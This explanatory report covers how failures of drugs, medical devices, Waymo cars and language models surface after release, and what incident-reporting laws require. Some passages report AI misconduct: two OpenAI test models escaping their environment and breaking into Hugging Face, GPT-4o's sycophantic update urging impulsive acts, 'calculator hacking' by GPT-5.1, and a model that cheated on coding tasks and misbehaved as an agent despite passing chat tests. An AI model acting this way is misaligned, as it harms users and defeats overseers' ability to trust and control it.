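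In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals' reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered fewer than 1 percent of their problems with medical devices, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Manufacturers already had a legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries, and Congress extended reporting duties to hospitals in 1990. The figure is old, but underreporting persists because manufacturers can report only the problems they hear about. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that reporting systems missed a median of 94 percent of drug reactions, with a range of 82 to 98 percent in the middle half of the studies. Sixty reports could therefore represent about 330 reactions or about 3,000, so an analyst cannot estimate the true number by multiplying reports by a standard correction.

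A vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, shows what each kind of surveillance contributes. In trials before its US approval in 1998, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. By July 1999, the passive system had received 15 reports after about 1.5 million doses. About that many cases would have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination, so the count alone was weak evidence. But officials knew that many cases go unreported, and most of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose, so they recommended suspending the vaccine while they investigated.

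To measure the risk, researchers then sought out infants who had had the obstruction and compared their vaccination records with those of other infants. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Since each infant received at most three doses, even the lower risk implies that about 50 extra cases had occurred by the time 15 reports to the passive system gave the warning.

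Active surveillance depends on knowing who was exposed. The FDA's Sentinel system can search insurance and health records for people who took a particular drug, because those records list prescriptions. It works less well for devices, since US insurance claims generally do not identify the exact model. Registries solve this for some implants by recording each device and any later operation to replace it.

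AI systems in medicine have a worse version of the same problem, because software can change without any change to the machine it runs on. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's reports on roughly 950 devices with AI functions and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing their safety. Hospitals could make active surveillance possible by recording the AI version and its advice in each patient's file. For a consumer chatbot, the developer could instead ask a random sample of consenting users what happened to them. If 1,000 people who had been told to wait all answered and none had been harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm would still be 3 in 1,000, so such a survey could measure common harm but would probably miss a rare catastrophe.

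### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
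| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | At most 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Outsiders may therefore learn that incidents occurred without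 learning which model was involved. They will also be unable to calculate an incident rate, because the law does not require reports to include how much the models were used.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most failures. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines that term, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It usually excludes *near misses*, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

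That limit mattered within the law's first year. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. If the first annual summary lists no critical incidents, that is not evidence that nothing serious happened.

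OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposes that developers monitor for conduct that *could* get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. That would cover some near misses, but only of this kind. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), and the case could reveal more about what happened than an incident report would have.

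*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law's 72-hour reporting deadline should bring warnings sooner than California's 15-day deadline, though early reports will tend to be less complete. A short deadline does not help detect failures that the developer never recognises.

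The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's, which mainly covers catastrophes and loss of control. It includes any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment, so one patient's death could qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident once they have established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and always within the deadlines. They must also collect performance data throughout the system's life rather than only wait for complaints. These data could in principle supply the missing exposure, but the provider holds them, and the Act does not require it to publish them.

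The European rules also have gaps. For AI already subject to the EU's medical-device rules, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so reports of injuries go through the device system. Evidence about the same general-purpose model could therefore go to different authorities, depending on the product that uses it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

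All of these laws depend on developers to notice incidents and report them honestly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence before governments settle on stricter rules, but also calls for the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

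In November 2026, California's government proposed wider incident reporting and mandatory independent checks during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. Independent checks could uncover incidents that a developer had missed or concealed. To calculate failure rates from the reports, the state would also have to ask how much each model version was used for each type of task. Developers of hosted models already have much of that information.

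## Systems studied both before and after release

A few systems have public evidence from both before release and later use. Comparing the two shows what the early tests missed and whether the developer could have run a better test before release with the data, staff and tools it had.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not need FDA review, and nobody had to notify a central body if faulty AI led to poor care.

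Before release, Epic built and checked its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it about four times in five.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

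Much of the gap comes from what Epic chose to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis, but by then an alert is of little use. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

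Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not call Epic's own analysis wrong, and said the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset. Later evidence supports the Michigan side on whether the model predicts sepsis early enough to help patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests.

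The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 across three studies. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

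According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses a definition of sepsis that matches the international consensus, and hospitals can adjust it with data from their past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original and updated versions of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. False alarms remain common, since only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases. The threshold needed to catch that share varied from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital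 that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Epic could have found the main problem before release. The Michigan study came about three years after the model's release, but it needed only existing patient records, a clinical definition of sepsis and the times at which clinicians acted. A hospital can also run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mainly by Google staff, includes such silent trials among the last steps before broad release. To learn how much performance varies between hospitals, Epic would have needed data from more than three health systems, but it could have obtained that before release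 too.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

One bad model is weak evidence about medical AI in general, so it helps to look at every device the FDA has let onto the market. Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The route does not require a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

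Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, in 182 events, 109 of which were due to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

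That looks like strong support for testing devices in patients first, but a later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled, typically after about 15 months:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
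| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference between the first two rows shrank once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 3.7 percent if it had a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it did not. The uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the gap between them. Products that combine software with hardware had a far higher risk than software alone, perhaps because more parts can fail.

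Neither analysis adjusted for how much hospitals used each device. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. These companies may release products too fast, as the researchers suggest, but they may also sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they don't show how many.

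Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 12 had reported problems with how people used them, the most common kind of problem. Testing an algorithm on stored scans will not reveal that radiologists misread the display, but a small trial with radiologists might. Many recalls also came early, which suggests that some faults were common enough for a modest trial to find.

A device is recalled only after someone notices a fault, so a recall rate can miss devices that work badly. Neither study includes the original Epic sepsis model, because the FDA never cleared it.

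### How often drugs turn out to have unknown risks

Drugs provide a useful base rate because regulators require trials in patients before approval and researchers have followed the results for years. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. By early 2017, 71 of them (32 percent) had at least one *postmarket safety event*, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new label warning of the most prominent kind, or a safety notice from the FDA. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases doctors kept using the drug, but with more care.

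The size and length of trials explain much of this. Most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears in a trial of 1,000 patients could still affect 3,000 people if a million take the drug. A harm that takes two years to develop would not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

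Scale and time may not fully explain the safety events. They were about twice as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Reviewers under time pressure may have missed problems, though drugs with ambiguous evidence may also take longer to review. Safety events were also about twice as frequent after accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on earlier evidence.

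*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a newer study of 52 cancer drugs, found that 69 percent had safety actions after approval. It also counted ordinary new label warnings, so the higher figure does not show that drugs have become riskier.

A developer of medical AI can take the 32 percent as a rough guide to how much careful testing misses. The comparison is loose because developers can fix software quickly and many AI products reach patients with far less testing than drugs do.

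### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
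| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the counties where it operates. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Since some districts are more dangerous than others, it weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

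The comparison is still open to several objections. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo has no benchmark for sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average also includes older cars with fewer safety features, though this seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent below those of all drivers and 90 percent below those of people driving recent models. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a collision between two other cars swerving around a stopped Waymo. Police data leave out uninvolved vehicles too, but a driverless car may cause such crashes more or less often than a human driver does.

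Waymo also pools results from all its software versions, so a recent version could be worse than earlier ones without changing the total much. Other researchers can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation, but the mileage comes from the company. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. That limits the result to such roads but does not make it wrong there. None of these objections seems large enough to account for a gap of more than 800 injury crashes.

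The reduction was much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169.

### Why the same miles say little about deaths

Chance alone would typically change a count of 183 injury crashes by no more than about 27, or 15 percent, in either direction. Even if Waymo had missed half of its injury crashes, the true total would be 366, far below the 1,024 expected with human drivers.

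Deaths are much rarer. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would cause about three over this distance. The paper calculates that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, and Waymo has driven just short of that. Even a record with no deaths would therefore barely settle the question. A single death would leave it open, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 20 percent chance of causing one or none. The calculation is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads, but a somewhat different rate would not change the conclusion.

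Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. It counts them among serious injuries, so a car that rarely injured people but often killed them would not look safe.

How many more miles Waymo needs depends on how safe its cars are. If their fatality rate is also 82 percent below the human rate, about 435 million miles would give a 79 percent chance of showing that the rate is lower than the human one. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total in 2027. If the rate is only 20 percent lower, Waymo would need the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

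Simulation can give developers some evidence about fatal crashes before release. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations covered only crashes that people caused, and a driverless car may also make mistakes that few people would make.

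### The freeway suspension

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

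Waymo stopped all freeway rides the same day. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on city streets continued.

The company said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The crash comparison would not include such near misses even if they had happened on a city street, and it leaves out freeways because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles there. The 82 percent figure and the ban are compatible because they concern different roads and different kinds of event.

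It also matters that three cars made the same mistake. A confused human driver usually endangers one car, but Waymo's cars share software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. A fleet with a good average record can therefore still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation.

Similar incidents had occurred on May 18. The department had imposed an earlier restriction and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the problem persisted, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes that the ban also followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles. At the end of November, Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported two more recalls, one of which still had no fix.

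Waymo could have tested for this failure before letting passengers back on the freeway. Road closures are common, and a company can stage them on a private track with cones, barriers and parked trucks. It can also drive past real ones with a person ready to take over, which is how Waymo has continued its freeway testing since the ban. Waymo may well have done both after May, but any testing it did failed to reveal that the repair was inadequate. A few successful passes would have been weak evidence that the repair worked, because software that still failed at one closure in 50 would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 different closures without a mistake.

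### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please the user. Besides flattering people, the model encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update, decided to release it and later withdrew it.

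The update passed most of its checks. Results from OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, were generally good. Users also seemed to like the update in an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the rest keep the old one. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing it as a risk for some time.

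OpenAI also had staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI gave the A/B test too much weight. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then measured the result using similar ratings and preferences. Both a more flattering model and a more helpful one would score well on such a test, so the good score could not distinguish between them. The testers' impressions, though vague, did not depend on whether users felt pleased.

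OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Monitoring worked quickly because the behaviour was common and easy to recognise once people looked for it. A dangerous answer in one of every million conversations would probably not have shown up over a weekend.

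Even a few days exposed many people to the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which means an average of at least 70 million a day. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice.

Testers could have run a simple test by writing messages in which a user describes a reckless plan or a false belief and comparing how often the old and new models endorsed it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user ratings are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates first with volunteers, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

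Some of the later evidence on those promises is mixed. OpenAI now forecasts several related behaviours before release, but GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance about three times as often as the company had forecast.

### Missing tests, overridden warnings and scale

The cases differ in what an earlier test could have achieved:

| Failure | Time until discovery | Earlier test that might have shown it | Main reason it got through |
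|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model gave little early warning | About three years | Past records, scored only up to the point where clinicians acted | Missing test |
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | About two days | Messages that invite the model to endorse a bad idea | Missing test and overridden warning |
| Waymo cars entered freeway closures again | Nearly six months after the May incidents | Many staged or supervised closures | Repair not tested well enough |
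| New drugs had unknown risks | Median of 4.2 years | Often none of practical size or length | Scale and time |

Epic and OpenAI both had plenty of test data, and more of the same kind would not have helped. With twice its 400,000 encounters, Epic would still have measured whether the model agreed with clinicians who had already acted. A larger A/B test of GPT-4o would have measured more precisely how much users liked it. Similarly, an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release.

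The GPT-4o case is the only one in which the public records show that people deciding on a release overrode a warning from their own testers. Waymo did respond to the May incidents. The organisations still using Epic's original model in 2025 had access to published evidence against it, but some may have lacked the staff to switch or may have adjusted how they used the alerts.

Most of the failures that only large-scale use could reveal are in the drug study, though the researchers did not sort the events by whether a larger trial could have found them. The rotavirus vaccine described earlier is a clear example, because a risk of one in several thousand was too small for its trials to establish. Measuring Waymo's fatality rate also requires large-scale use, but no failure has come to light there, and how safe the cars are is not yet known.

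The right test is easy to name after a failure, but a developer cannot run all of the thousands of possible tests before release. It is fairer to judge the developer by whether anyone had identified the risk in advance. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, Waymo had seen its cars enter construction zones, and, according to Singh, researchers already knew that billing codes were a poor guide to who has sepsis. All three developers could therefore have chosen the right test without hindsight.

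### How far these cases generalise

These cases are public because something went wrong and someone noticed. Suppose that tests before release catch 95 of every 100 serious faults, and that a better test could have caught each of the other five. Anyone who read only about those five would wrongly conclude that developers test badly. Readers could also overestimate how well developers test, because case histories leave out failures that nobody has discovered. Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate what share of failures better testing would prevent, or to judge whether language models are better tested than medical devices.

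The studies of drugs and devices avoid part of this problem because they start from every approved product, including those that caused no trouble. They can measure how often regulators or manufacturers acted after approval. They still miss harms that went unnoticed, and they rarely show whether an earlier test would have found the fault.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. The GPT-4o update shows that good test results and satisfied users do not guarantee acceptable behaviour, and Epic's model shows that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a tool that gives little early warning. To learn how often such failures happen, researchers would need a sample of releases chosen before anyone knew their outcomes, with a record of which tests the developer ran and what it expected. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 come close to this for one model and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

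## When users, tasks or versions change after testing

A test result holds for the users, tasks and software version in the test, and any of these can change after release. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions tested and the conditions in which the system is later used. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when a hospital starts treating more cancer patients. In *concept drift*, the right answer to the same input changes. Early in 2020, for example, the right advice for someone with a mild cough changed from carrying on as normal to staying at home.

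A developer can sometimes correct for covariate shift with arithmetic. If type *k* makes up a share *wₖ* of all inputs and the system fails on a fraction *fₖ* of them, the overall failure rate is

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Suppose a triage chatbot gives wrong advice in 1 percent of routine cases and 10 percent of emergencies. In a test where 5 percent of cases are emergencies, it fails 1.45 percent of the time. If emergencies later make up 20 percent of cases, the developer can estimate a failure rate of 2.8 percent without running a new test. This correction no longer works if the new inputs include types that the test left out, if cases within a type become harder, or if there is concept drift, because answers that testers marked as right may now be wrong. A new version of the system also changes the failure rates *fₖ*, even if users and right answers stay the same.

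### Patients are not test cases

Testers usually give a model a complete and clear description of a medical case, which patients rarely do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario could indicate.

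The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

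| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing care, and they were worse at naming conditions. The drop from 95 to 35 percent probably overstates the practical loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and the models may have listed more conditions than the participants, who named 1.33 on average. The choice of care matters more for safety, and the gap there was at least 12 points on average.

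Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models' responses included a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, well below their rate when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants gave only part of the necessary information in their opening message, though seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34 percent were correct, compared with 39 percent of those participants finally listed. Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. Two people described the bleeding scenario in very similar messages, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

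Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20 percent of their users got the matching scenario right. The simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, did better than real people and varied much less. How often they named conditions correctly in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did. This gives reason for caution about the scripted patient replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed. Scripted replies can show whether a model asks for missing facts, but not whether real patients would supply them.

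The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now more than two years old. Current models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main obstacle in this study. Newer models may be better at drawing the facts out of users, but only another trial with real people can show whether they are.

Two newer trials suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the chatbot's design and on who uses it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 US adults who used the Google Health app. Some talked to an agent designed to gather background, explain what to expect and build a list of questions for the doctor. Others talked to a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. Both clinicians and participants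 rated the purpose-built agent higher, which shows that a developer can improve results without a better model. But the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so expert graders alone would have missed much of what users experienced. The trial had no group without AI and did not test whether people chose the right level of care.

In the other trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases with or without a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. Medical students already know which details matter and how to describe them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague account and a problem a clinician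 can work on. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study the paper cites, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

### Tasks that no test covered

People also use AI systems in ways the developer did not plan for. In a 2026 KFF poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 percent of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A developer that tested a general chatbot mainly on office work would have little evidence about how it affects that decision.

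New tools create combinations that nobody has tested. A model with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. Testers who check private files and email separately may find that the model handles each safely, but not notice that it can now email the contents of a private file to a stranger.

A more autonomous system takes more actions between human checks. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 steps. The chance of at least one harmful action is 0.2 percent in a 20-step task and about 18 percent in a 2,000-step task. If a person approved each step and caught nine in ten harmful actions, the risk in the longer task would be about 2 percent. Removing that approval therefore raises the risk about ninefold, even though the model has not changed.

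Longer sessions can also reverse a comparison between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations, though real sessions can be much longer. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred this user to outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, whereas GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would probably have favoured GPT-4o, even though a person whose delusions are growing needs help more as the conversation continues.

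Safety training can widen the gap between tested and untested tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Good chat results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave, even one that runs on the same model.

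### The same name, a different system

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each one was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The March version of GPT-4 followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version mostly gave only an answer, about four characters long, and called almost every number composite.

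In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the many readers who took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. They pointed out that a model may have an ability but not show it in response to a particular prompt, and that later training often changes behaviour without removing the ability. The first version of the paper they were responding to had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither could really tell the two apart.

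The 84 percent figure comes from the revised paper, which includes composites, but it does not settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and most composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Someone who checked only those three divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 91 percent on that test. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites without small factors, which make up about 5 percent of composites in that range, and this shortcut gets all of them wrong.

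The change in behaviour still mattered to anyone who relied on the model. For example, the June version of GPT-4 more often added text around its code, so a program that ran the output directly would fail even if the code was correct. A change in a model's behaviour can also be as serious for safety as a change in its capabilities.

OpenAI had labelled those two versions as different, but providers often change a model without saying so. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made hourly checks for more than four months on 189 *endpoints*, the addresses through which software sends requests to a model. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or nearly one per endpoint per year, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all the suspected changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be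 stable because anyone can check the original. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Most of the others remain unexplained, and some may have been harmless hardware or software changes.

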